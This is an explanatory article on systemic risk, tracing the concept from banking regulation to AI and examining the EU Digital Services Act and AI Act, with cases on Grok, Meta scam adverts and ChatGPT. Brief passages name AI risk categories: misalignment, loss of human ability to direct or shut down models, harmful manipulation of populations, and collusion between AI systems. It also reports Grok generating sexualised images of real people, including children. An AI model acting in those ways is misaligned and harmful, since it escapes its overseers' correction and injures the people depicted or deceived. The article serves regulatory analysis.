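# Systemic risks from AI: harms that cascade, accumulate or emerge beyond the fault of any one provider

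## What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than one of its parts, breaks down or suffers serious damage. Economists and bank supervisors developed the idea for finance, where many banks weakening at once does far more damage than one bank failing. Since the early 2020s, lawmakers and researchers have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), because some harms from AI are not caused by any single faulty model or careless company. Many institutions may rely on one model and make the same mistake on the same day. A failure in one service may bring down others, or the output of AI systems may change the data that later systems learn from. Small harms may also add up, and a society may come to depend on a service it cannot replace.

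The EU uses the term "systemic risk" in two digital laws, the Digital Services Act of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024, but defines it only in the second, as Palumbo (2026) points out in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*. Writers on AI safety use the term in another way. Its meanings in finance are older and more exact, though they differ from one another.

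### Three definitions from finance

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, defined systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They wrote that it can be recognised when most or all of the parts move together, as when bank failures cluster in one country or across several.

They found three different ideas in the literature under this broad definition. In a macroshock, one large event hits most of the economy at about the same time. In a chain reaction, Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and B then defaults on Bank C, even if only A suffered the original shock. A common shock spreads through similarities between banks rather than debts. When one bank fails, investors look for others with similar holdings and pull their money out before they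 know which of those banks are sound.

Kaufman and Scott thought there was little evidence for chain reactions among banks, at least in the United States. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected every creditor, so no bank lost anything, but congressional staff estimated what would have happened without that protection. Even at a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, only 27 banks would have become insolvent. In a simulation of US interbank lending in early 1998, with a loss rate of 40 percent, the failure of the largest borrower caused two to six other banks to fail, which held under 1 percent of all bank assets. When trouble did spread, it was almost entirely to banks with similar holdings.

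These exercises count direct debts but leave out panics and falling asset prices, so they probably understate the danger. The causes of US bank failures in the Depression are also disputed. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of them to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that traces most of them to the banks' own weaknesses. The relative weight of the two mechanisms still matters, because institutions that share an exposure can fail together even if they owe each other nothing.

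Schwarcz, a law professor, compared several definitions and found that they disagreed about what triggers a crisis and what counts as its result. They shared only a trigger followed by a chain of bad economic consequences. In his own definition, an economic shock triggers the failure of a chain of markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, which makes capital more expensive or scarcer. This last step is his main addition, because it places the damage outside the failing firms, on everyone who needs to borrow. He also added markets to the definition. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, was not a bank, but its positions were so large that closing them in a hurry could have frozen several credit markets. He distinguished systemic risk from "systematic" risk, the ordinary market downturns that hit nearly every investor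 and that nobody can diversify away.

The third definition, a legal one, comes from Article 2(c) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board. It describes systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The potential for harm is enough, without a chain of events or a trigger, so a supervisor may act before anything has failed. A 2019 amendment made clear that the economy in question can be that of a single member state. Both versions add that every type of intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree".

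None of this gave supervisors a way to measure systemic risk. Six years after Kaufman and Scott wrote, *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* still called the term "vague and amorphous" and asked whether anyone could use it to identify in advance the firms whose failure would cause significant economic damage.

### Sound banks in an unsound system

The case for treating the system as more than its members rests on a fairly simple mechanism, which an invented bank can illustrate. The bank owns assets worth 100 and owes 92, so its capital is 8, or 8 percent of its assets, and its managers want to keep it there. If asset prices fall by 2 percent, the bank has 98 in assets and 6 in capital, a ratio of about 6 percent. To get back to 8 percent, it must shrink its assets to 75, so it sells 23 and repays debt with the proceeds, which is easy and prudent for a single bank.

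If every bank holds similar assets and makes the same calculation, all of them try to sell nearly a quarter of what they own, and few buyers remain. If prices drop another 5 percent before the sales go through, each bank has assets of about 93 against debts of 92 and is close to insolvency. No manager broke a rule, but each bank took the market price as given, though the price depended on what all the banks did.

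*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues, 2009) describes the same spiral and calls the belief that safe banks add up to a safe system a fallacy of composition. It observes that highly regulated institutions in regulated jurisdictions were at the centre of the crisis that began in 2007. Applying the same rules more widely would therefore not have addressed the problem.

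Crockett (2000) made this argument before the crisis, in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements. He distinguished microprudential supervision, which aims to limit the failure of individual institutions, chiefly to protect depositors, from macroprudential supervision, which aims to limit the cost of financial distress to the economy as a whole. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities, where a microprudential supervisor monitors each security and a macroprudential supervisor monitors the whole portfolio.

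Borio (2003) explains in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* that a microprudential supervisor can ignore correlations between banks and treat risk as coming from outside. For a macroprudential supervisor, correlations and shared exposures are central, and risk comes partly from the banks' own behaviour. Borio concludes that the soundness of every firm is neither necessary nor sufficient for the stability of the system. It is not necessary because the economy can absorb an occasional failure, and it is not sufficient because firms may protect their own soundness in ways that hurt all of them, as in the example above.

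Crockett also said that costly crises sometimes start with one firm's collapse, but more often with groups of institutions exposed to the same risk. In 2010 the EU gave the macroprudential task to its new Systemic Risk Board, alongside three authorities for banks, insurers and securities markets. The Board collects data across the whole system and issues warnings and recommendations, but it cannot do much alone. According to the preamble of its founding regulation, macroprudential oversight is not meaningful unless it can somehow affect the supervision of individual firms.

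### Harm when every provider has met its duties

Applying this reasoning to AI requires a few terms. A provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and places it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and firms can build it into many products. The value chain is the sequence of firms from the provider of a model, through those that build on it, to those that use the product. For example, a laboratory (the model provider) may license a language model to a software company (the system provider), which turns it into a tool for sorting job applications and sells the tool to a supermarket (the deployer).

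For systemic risk, it is more useful to ask whether the harm in such a chain would still occur if every provider had met its duties than to ask which firm was at fault. Three invented cases show the uses and limits of this question.

A company that sells a program for reading X-rays skips a required test on images from older machines, and hospitals with those machines then miss tumours. The test would have revealed the flaw before the sale, so this is a defective product and not a systemic risk. The remedy is to make the company comply and pay.

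In another case, a fraudster uses a language model to write letters that imitate a bank's. The provider had tested the model and installed every safeguard that the law required, but some letters got through anyway. The fraudster is plainly at fault. A risk is therefore not necessarily systemic just because the harm would occur even if the provider behaved well. One also has to ask whether it would occur if deployers and users behaved well.

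Suppose that twenty lenders use twenty credit-scoring systems, all accurate, tested and lawful. A large employer in the region announces job cuts. Every system correctly scores local borrowers as riskier, and all twenty lenders reduce credit in the same week. Healthy local businesses cannot roll over their loans, so they start to default. Crockett described the same pattern among banks in a recession, when tightening lending standards is sensible for one bank but makes borrowers worse credit risks if all banks do it. The defaults happen even though no system was defective and neither the providers nor anyone else was at fault.

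Such cases resist the usual remedies partly because of incentives. Schwarcz compared systemic risk to the tragedy of the commons, in which a shared pasture is overgrazed because each herder gains by adding another animal. Without regulation, market participants don't have enough reason to limit their own risk-taking to protect others. In *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz (2018) later criticized much of the regulation after the financial crisis for focusing on entities and largely ignoring markets, and described some of it as punitive and misguided, a response to the human urge to assign blame.

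A weakness of the fault question is that its answer depends on which duties providers have. A legislature could require the provider of each credit-scoring system to find out how many lenders use similar systems and to build in some variety. A provider that ignored this would be in breach, and the third case would start to resemble the first. But there is a practical limit to how far the law can extend these duties, because a provider can inspect its own product but usually can't inspect its competitors' products or know what all the deployers together will do with them.

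### Four criteria and four levels

Classifying harms by who could have prevented them leaves open how large or lasting they are. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) addresses both, and is the fullest attempt to adapt the financial concept of systemic risk to AI. It proposes four criteria, drawing on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems.

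The first criterion is scale, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, which is damage to a group, an institution or a public good that exceeds the sum of the injuries to individuals. The third is irreversibility, or at least the possibility of it. The fourth is complexity, meaning that connections between the parts let a failure spread and make its course hard to predict.

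Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. They regard that as a serious harm to one person, but not a systemic risk as long as such cases stay exceptional. The risk becomes systemic, in their view, when plausible falsehoods reach the public in bulk and people stop trusting sources of information, including evidence in court. Even if a publisher corrects each falsehood, the corrections do not easily restore that trust.

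They also distinguish four levels at which the risk can arise.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example from Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model or platform, and its fault reaches all of them | A leading language model with biased outputs distorts hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Different models fail in the same way or at the same time | Institutions with similarly trained models move together and amplify swings in the market |
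| Model and platform | A platform spreads or reinforces what a model produces | The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X |
| Model and institution | An authority or firm builds a model into high-stakes decisions | Police forecasting software carries old biases into the allocation of patrols |

At the single-model level, one provider's model can be a systemic risk if enough of society relies on it. The risk does not have to involve many companies, as it did in the case of the twenty lenders, and the provider may well be at fault. If the X-ray company had supplied nearly every hospital on a continent, its skipped test would have been an ordinary breach of duty with a systemic result. "Systemic" describes the reach and nature of the damage, while fault concerns its origin. Any combination of the two can occur, but systemic damage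 without fault is the hardest for the law to deal with.

The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a test, because Hacker and colleagues set no threshold for any of the four criteria and give no rule for a harm that meets only two or three. They applied it to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and all three qualified. Even if each verdict is right, it is unclear what sort of widespread harm would fail. Part of the reason is that their criteria are broader than the financial definition. Kaufman and Scott described systemic risk in terms of breakdown, whereas a slow loss of trust or a lasting disadvantage for a minority can meet the newer criteria while courts, banks and newspapers keep working. Hacker and colleagues also credit Schwarcz with a definition, about successive losses along a chain of institutions, that is Kaufman's. Schwarcz quoted it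 as one of several that did not agree.

### The wider use in AI safety

In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from AI systems, the meaning of "systemic" has shifted further. An important early work was a 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI by Risto Uuk, Kasirzadeh and colleagues. Palumbo cites it as an example of scholarship that treats the AI Act's category of systemic risk as essentially open-ended. Others wanted a much narrower category. Hacker and colleagues recall a dispute, during the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, over whether the term should cover mainly extreme societal and existential risks. They describe such risks as the subject of AI safety, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

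*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses the term in a third way. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause. Misuse means people deliberately do harm with AI, and misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Systemic risks are the remainder, threats that "no single actor intended" and that arise as AI becomes part of economic, social and political life. Examples include the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the loss of skills that people hand over to machines, and failures that cascade through infrastructure. No single AI system has to behave badly for any of these to happen. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are loose and that most real risks will mix several causes.

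This definition comes close to defining systemic risk by fault, and it classifies some cases differently from the financial one. Suppose that a hidden flaw in one model stopped payments across Europe for a week. Kaufman and Scott would call that systemic because a whole system broke down. Grey and Segerie would first have to look at the cause, and if the model had been pursuing a goal of its own, they would classify the event as misalignment. Mass unemployment through automation is a standard example of systemic risk for Grey and Segerie, but it might not meet Schwarcz's definition, which requires both an initial shock and a chain of failures, because it could come about over many years with neither.

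The harms that concern the two traditions also differ in how easily they can be measured. Schwarcz's crisis ends with capital becoming more expensive or scarcer, which a central bank can observe every day. Grey and Segerie worry about the gradual loss of human agency, which has no market price. The EU's digital laws require companies to assess risks to things like civic discourse, and Palumbo sees a similar difficulty in deciding how to assess such a risk and at what point it becomes systemic.

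## Systemic risk in the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry or index other people's content, such as social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. It lists several kinds of systemic risk but does not define the term, so companies must look for such risks every year without a test for what counts as one. The Act also uses the phrase more loosely than bank supervisors do, because a risk can be systemic even if no system breaks down, and somebody may well be at fault.

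### From user numbers to a yearly audit

The duties on systemic risk apply only to very large services. Under Article 33, these are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designates each one by a formal decision and had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is based only on the number of users, so a service where 50 million people exchange recipes has the same duties as one where they follow politics.

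Article 34(1) requires each company to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, operation or use of its service. It names four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and media pluralism;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to physical or mental well-being.

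The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give little detail on the third group. Hacker and colleagues attribute this to persistent disagreement among member states over what platforms should do about political speech. A company must also do a separate assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on any of these risks.

Article 34(2) requires the company to take into account the design of its recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees next. The company also has to consider its content moderation, terms of service, selection of advertisements and use of data, as well as deliberate manipulation, for example through fake accounts.

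Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. A company might redesign a feature, adjust its recommender or label realistic fake images of real people. Palumbo finds no indication that a company must act on every risk it identifies. The company chooses which risks to reduce and how, and the Commission supervises the choice. Under Article 36, if a crisis seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission can order one or more companies to assess how their services contribute to the threat and to take measures. Under Article 37, independent auditors check each company's compliance every year at the company's expense. The company must also publish its risk and audit reports.

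### Harm from lawful content and working software

Suppose a fourteen-year-old watches a dieting video to the end, and the recommender offers her more until, within weeks, they make up most of her feed. Each video is lawful, and the software works as intended because it correctly predicts what she will watch. A rule against faulty products would therefore be hard to apply. A lawyer could argue that the feed itself is defective, but would probably have to show that it injured a particular child. Under the Digital Services Act, a foreseeable negative effect on minors is enough to oblige the company to examine the feed and consider changing it.

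In July 2026 the Commission objected under the Act to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In November, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported a similar concern about TikTok's recommendations.

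The Act also covers harm that comes mainly from how people use a service. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission published a provisional finding about fraud, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to make it look as if public figures had profited from an investment.

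The fraudsters are to blame for each advertisement. The Commission's complaint is that Meta did not study their tactics well enough or adapt its systems to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Which system is at risk, and when

Palumbo distinguishes two meanings of "systemic". The word may describe where a risk comes from, because a platform is a complex system through which harm spreads, or it may describe what is in danger, such as the flow of news or the conduct of an election. Under the first meaning, a company can assess harm to privacy much as it already does under EU data-protection law, person by person, with some extra attention to how the harm spreads. Under the second, it must also assess whether the conditions in which people enjoy their rights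 are deteriorating.

Palumbo accepts both meanings but argues that the Act must include the second, because legislators would not have needed a new category just to cover how harm spreads through a large platform. Any sensible assessment of the platform would already consider that. This is a fair inference, though laws often contain words that add little. The recitals are stronger evidence for the second meaning, because they describe large-scale harm to systems on which society depends.

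Article 34 is also unclear about which parts of a company's operations it covers. It refers to a service and its "related systems", which, as Hacker and colleagues point out, could mean the whole platform, its recommender, its advertising software or a wider set of connected services. A company that interprets the term narrowly can leave the riskiest part out of its risk assessment.

The Act also does not set a threshold at which a risk becomes systemic. A platform that wrongly removes 10,000 lawful posts in a year, out of billions, has a tiny error rate, but the effect could still be serious if most of those posts came from journalists in one small member state in the week before an election. A threshold is especially hard to set for fundamental rights, because they belong to individuals and a count of violations does not show when the damage has reached a social system.

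Palumbo draws on Michele Loi and colleagues, who argue that no unified theory of systemic risk exists for society as a whole. They also describe a "convergence problem". As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, computer scientists, lawyers and risk engineers can each legitimately model the same platform's risks and reach incompatible results, and neither the regulator nor the platform has a principled way to choose between those results. According to Palumbo, the Commission assumes in its guidance on elections that everyone understands systemic risk the same way, without supplying the missing theory.

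Supervision is possible without a theory of systemic risk. Bank supervisors also worked for years without an agreed measure of it, though they at least had prices to monitor.

### Political choices by companies and the Commission

Without a test, somebody has to use judgement, and the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, whose work Hacker and colleagues discuss, stresses that turning broad values into concrete measures involves normative choices and power struggles among regulators, platforms, civil society and experts.

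Palumbo develops this concern into a constitutional objection. Earlier EU laws made companies assess risks to fundamental rights, which are at least established legal concepts. The Digital Services Act adds values such as civic discourse and public security, whose meaning is politically contested. It also leaves companies to decide whether to restrict one person's rights for the sake of such a value.

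Disinformation is the clearest example. A false post about a candidate may be lawful, so if a platform hides it to protect an election, the justification is almost entirely the platform's own decision about risk. Palumbo found that large platforms already report restrictions on lawful content as measures against systemic risk, for instance in Meta's 2024 report on Facebook.

Palumbo argues that platforms now hide lawful posts under a legal duty, supervised by an authority that can influence their decisions before and after they make them. This is Palumbo's answer to the objection that platforms were hiding such posts long before the Act and may run their services as they like. A user whose post disappears may not know whether the company or the Commission was behind it, and so may not know whom to challenge in court. The companies also have a conflict of interest, since they may prefer whatever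 measures suit their business.

The EU may lack the legal power to hand over such choices. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice limited the delegation of discretionary powers to private bodies, partly to keep political choices with the institutions responsible for them. Palumbo argues that lawyers need to examine whether the Act breaks this rule, but does not conclude that it does.

The scholar Martin Husovec reads Article 35 narrowly, as a duty that does not let the Commission demand new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. If he is right, the objection is much weaker, though platforms could still choose such restrictions themselves. Palumbo noted in January 2026 that European courts had never confirmed the broader reading.

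The vagueness also has an advantage. Because the four groups are not a complete list, the Act can cover harms that nobody foresaw. The EU adopted it in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a closed list of specific dangers written that year would probably not have included chatbots that undress people in photographs. Hacker and colleagues argue that even environmental damage can count as a systemic risk through its effects on health and fundamental rights, though Article 34 does not name it.

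This defence is sound, but it supports broad categories more than an open list. Sexualised images of real people fall under illegal content and gender-based violence, both of which the Act names. If a company overlooks a risk that the Act does not name, the Commission may find it hard to show that the company should have identified it.

### Each company assesses only itself

A company's assessment covers its own service and related systems. Suppose five platforms each adjust their recommenders to favour short, angry videos, and each change slightly worsens political debate. Each company could truthfully report a small effect, but none of the five reports would show the combined effect, the same problem as with the twenty lenders in the previous section.

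The Act offers partial remedies. The Commission and national regulators must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. Outside researchers can also request data from the companies. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes one such project, in which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites and so weaken media pluralism.

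Mitigation can also extend beyond one company. In the Meta case, the Commission suggested that the company exchange warnings with banks about suspected scams. But none of this requires anyone to work out how the platforms affect one another.

The Act also leaves out AI models that aren't part of a platform or search engine. It can therefore cover an image generator as a feature of a social network but not the same generator as a separate app.

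### Grok on X

xAI has built its chatbot, Grok, into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it produced sexualised images of them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users generated with Grok and spread on X.

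The harm came from the model and the platform together. When an image generator and a social network are separate, someone has to make a picture on one and then post it on the other. X combined the image generator with an audience, and other users could copy the request. Hacker and colleagues expect the resulting risk to exceed the sum of the risks from the model and the platform separately.

Even so, the provider was at fault in this case. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. She argues that the company had either removed safeguards or never built them.

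X's risk assessment also failed. None of the three annual reports it has published mentions Grok. One rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", and the reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access. Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok, because the chatbot, which exists in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system. If a company could decide for itself whether to assess a product, it could exempt a risky one from the Act by not mentioning it.

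The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before introducing them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same time, the Commission widened an older investigation into X's recommender system because X had announced a switch to one based on Grok. The longer statement that IT-Online reprinted lists Articles 34, 35 and 42 as the provisions X may have broken.

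Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December 2026. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission had fined X 120 million euros a year earlier, but over its blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered a deceptive design. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department has applied to support X. The investigation that led to the fine took two years. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028, though the Commission has promised to treat the case as a priority.

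Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed the separate ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in December 2026, when it could have enforced its existing rules. This argument is strong in Grok's case, because sexual images of children are among the most clearly illegal kinds of content. The ban may be more useful against tools unconnected to a very large platform.

Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram covered scam advertisements, but the Commission's provisional view is that Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics such as AI-made impersonations, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. X and Meta are both under investigation, so they are not a representative sample of the 28 services. Still, their record shows that a company can publish a risk report every year and miss or underrate a danger from generative AI, which produces text, images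 or other content.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot covered by these rules, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of its search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, so it has yet to complete its first risk assessment under them.

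The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It can search the web, but it also answers many questions from the model alone, and it is unclear how far the Act's duties extend to those answers. Someone who asks about a medicine may get a reply based on a web search one day and a reply from the model alone the next, and hardly notice the difference.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not seem to separate the two functions. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which was based on its social network, not its messaging. They think the chat function may count as a related system, which is also the issue in the Grok case. They argue that even if it does not, OpenAI's assessment should cover how the company trains the model and how ChatGPT selects and ranks sources, since both affect what people find when they search.

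### The overlap with the AI Act

The developer of a powerful model may also have to assess systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Recital 118 of that law aims to spare companies duplicate work. When a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model, the corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

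Palumbo takes this to mean that a company which complies with the Digital Services Act is presumed to comply with the AI Act too. Hacker and colleagues describe the presumption as based on these companies already being subject to the Digital Services Act. The difference would matter for a case like Grok. If the presumption depends on compliance, a platform that never assessed its chatbot doesn't benefit from it, but if being subject to the Digital Services Act is enough, the presumption could cover a model whose risks nobody has examined.

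The two laws also cover different ways that harm spreads. Hacker and colleagues call spread among a platform's users horizontal, and spread from a model into other firms' products built on it vertical. OpenAI's models run ChatGPT, but other companies build on them too. A risk report on ChatGPT's search function would not normally cover what happens when hospitals or banks use the same model. The exception in Recital 118 should cover such risks, but only if someone looks for them.

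Hacker and colleagues therefore propose a joint assessment. The platform would examine how the AI changes its existing risks, the developer would examine how the model behaves on that platform, and both would look for risks that only the combination creates. Without a joint assessment, they see little basis for the presumption. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act relied even more heavily on the Digital Services Act. They say it would have left advance investigations of such combined services entirely to the Commission's Digital Services Act team.

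## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and catastrophic risk in US law

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk, which the Digital Services Act does not. However, it limits the term to risks from the most advanced AI models, so a harm can damage a whole society and still fall outside the definition. California and New York also regulate the most powerful models, but their laws address catastrophic risk, which they define by the number of casualties or the size of the loss. California counts only damage from a single incident, which leaves out serious harm that builds up from many small events.

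### The three parts of Article 3(65)

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain.

The first condition concerns high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), a model has them if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models so far. The standard is relative, so it rises whenever a company releases a better model.

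The impact on the market can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Palumbo notes that "society as a whole" is vague enough to leave this seemingly closed list open in practice.

In a hypothetical case, a coding model has learned an insecure way to store passwords. A software company uses it to build an accounting program, which ten thousand small businesses buy. None of them chose the flaw, and few could find it. Under the definition, it is enough that harm can spread across the value chain like this, so a provider can't wait until it has spread before addressing the risk. The case might still fail the first condition, because older models write insecure code too.

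*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk, unlike the financial concept, also covers harm that arises when a model interacts with society. The definition does not mention breakdowns or chain reactions. Carey argues that the term stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do. The term's history supports this argument, since legislators added it late, after ChatGPT disrupted a draft that classified AI systems by their uses.

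### The compute threshold

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, determines which models carry the extra duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

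The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to do this many, and 10,000 such chips would need about twelve days. The threshold is practical because a provider can estimate the figure before training ends, without waiting to evaluate the finished model. Under Article 52(1), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 52 AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will.

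The provider may reply that its model's specific characteristics make the classification wrong. Hacker and colleagues go further, arguing that even proven high-impact capabilities are not enough, because a model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a model has to meet one of the two conditions. The wording of Article 51 supports the Commission's reading, though the provider's right of reply would make little sense if capabilities alone were enough. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

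A fixed threshold also goes out of date. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Their statement, which opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, said that the threshold had once applied to a handful of models but might apply to hundreds within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left it at 10^25.

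Hacker and colleagues object that compute is a poor guide to danger because a compute threshold can miss a small model used deep inside critical infrastructure and include a very large one that hardly anyone uses. The Commission's power to designate models is meant for cases that the threshold misses. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the list begins with the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and the compute, and later includes autonomy and reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

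### From evaluation to release

*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the provider of such a model four additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

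A provider can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, at least until a formal European standard exists. It can also use other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

Under the Code, the company identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for each. It then estimates each risk's probability and severity, using tests of the model and outside information. It decides whether the risks are acceptable using criteria that it sets itself and must justify to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

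For biological weapons, for example, a company might define one tier as a model that can explain textbook biology and a higher tier as a model that can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The company also has to leave a safety margin, since its tests may underestimate the model's abilities. Tiers work well for abilities that evaluators can measure in a laboratory, but they are harder to define for a harm such as a slow loss of trust in the news.

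### Five types of risk and four mandatory risks

Appendix 1 of the safety chapter starts from five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The three conditions of Article 3(65) return as "essential characteristics". Six others only contribute to the assessment:

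- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code requires a systemic risk to be linked to frontier capabilities. It treats chain reactions and irreversibility as secondary, though they matter a great deal in other accounts of systemic risk. Strictly applied, the Code would not treat a threat to every payment system in Europe as systemic if older models posed it to the same degree.

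Four risks are exempt from this sorting, because every signatory must treat them as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, if the model makes them much easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
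- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Providers can test for all four, at least in part, in a single model before its release. The appendix also lists possible sources of risk beyond the single model, including collusion and conflict with other AI systems, the number of users, and the vulnerability of the surroundings. But the assessment covers risks "stemming from the model", so nobody has to find out what several providers' models do together.

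### How fundamental rights can return

Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, but they appear on the mandatory list only as something that harmful manipulation could undermine. Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap, because discrimination or false information on a large scale could threaten society as seriously as the four listed risks.

Providers may still have to consider risks to rights under Measure 2.1(1) of the Code. Suppose a general-purpose model tends to rate women slightly below equally qualified men when employers use it to rank job applicants. The provider must consider discrimination when it lists the risks its model could pose, since Appendix 1 gives this as an example. It then examines the nature and sources of the risk, and the appendix names discriminatory bias as a possible source. Finally, it decides whether the risk is systemic. If it concludes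 that older models are just as biased, it can end the assessment there, which it could not do for biological weapons.

Even if discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, the provider may have more freedom in judging it. The provider must define measurable tiers for the four mandatory risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable. Hacker and colleagues therefore doubt that providers and the AI Office will look at such risks in practice.

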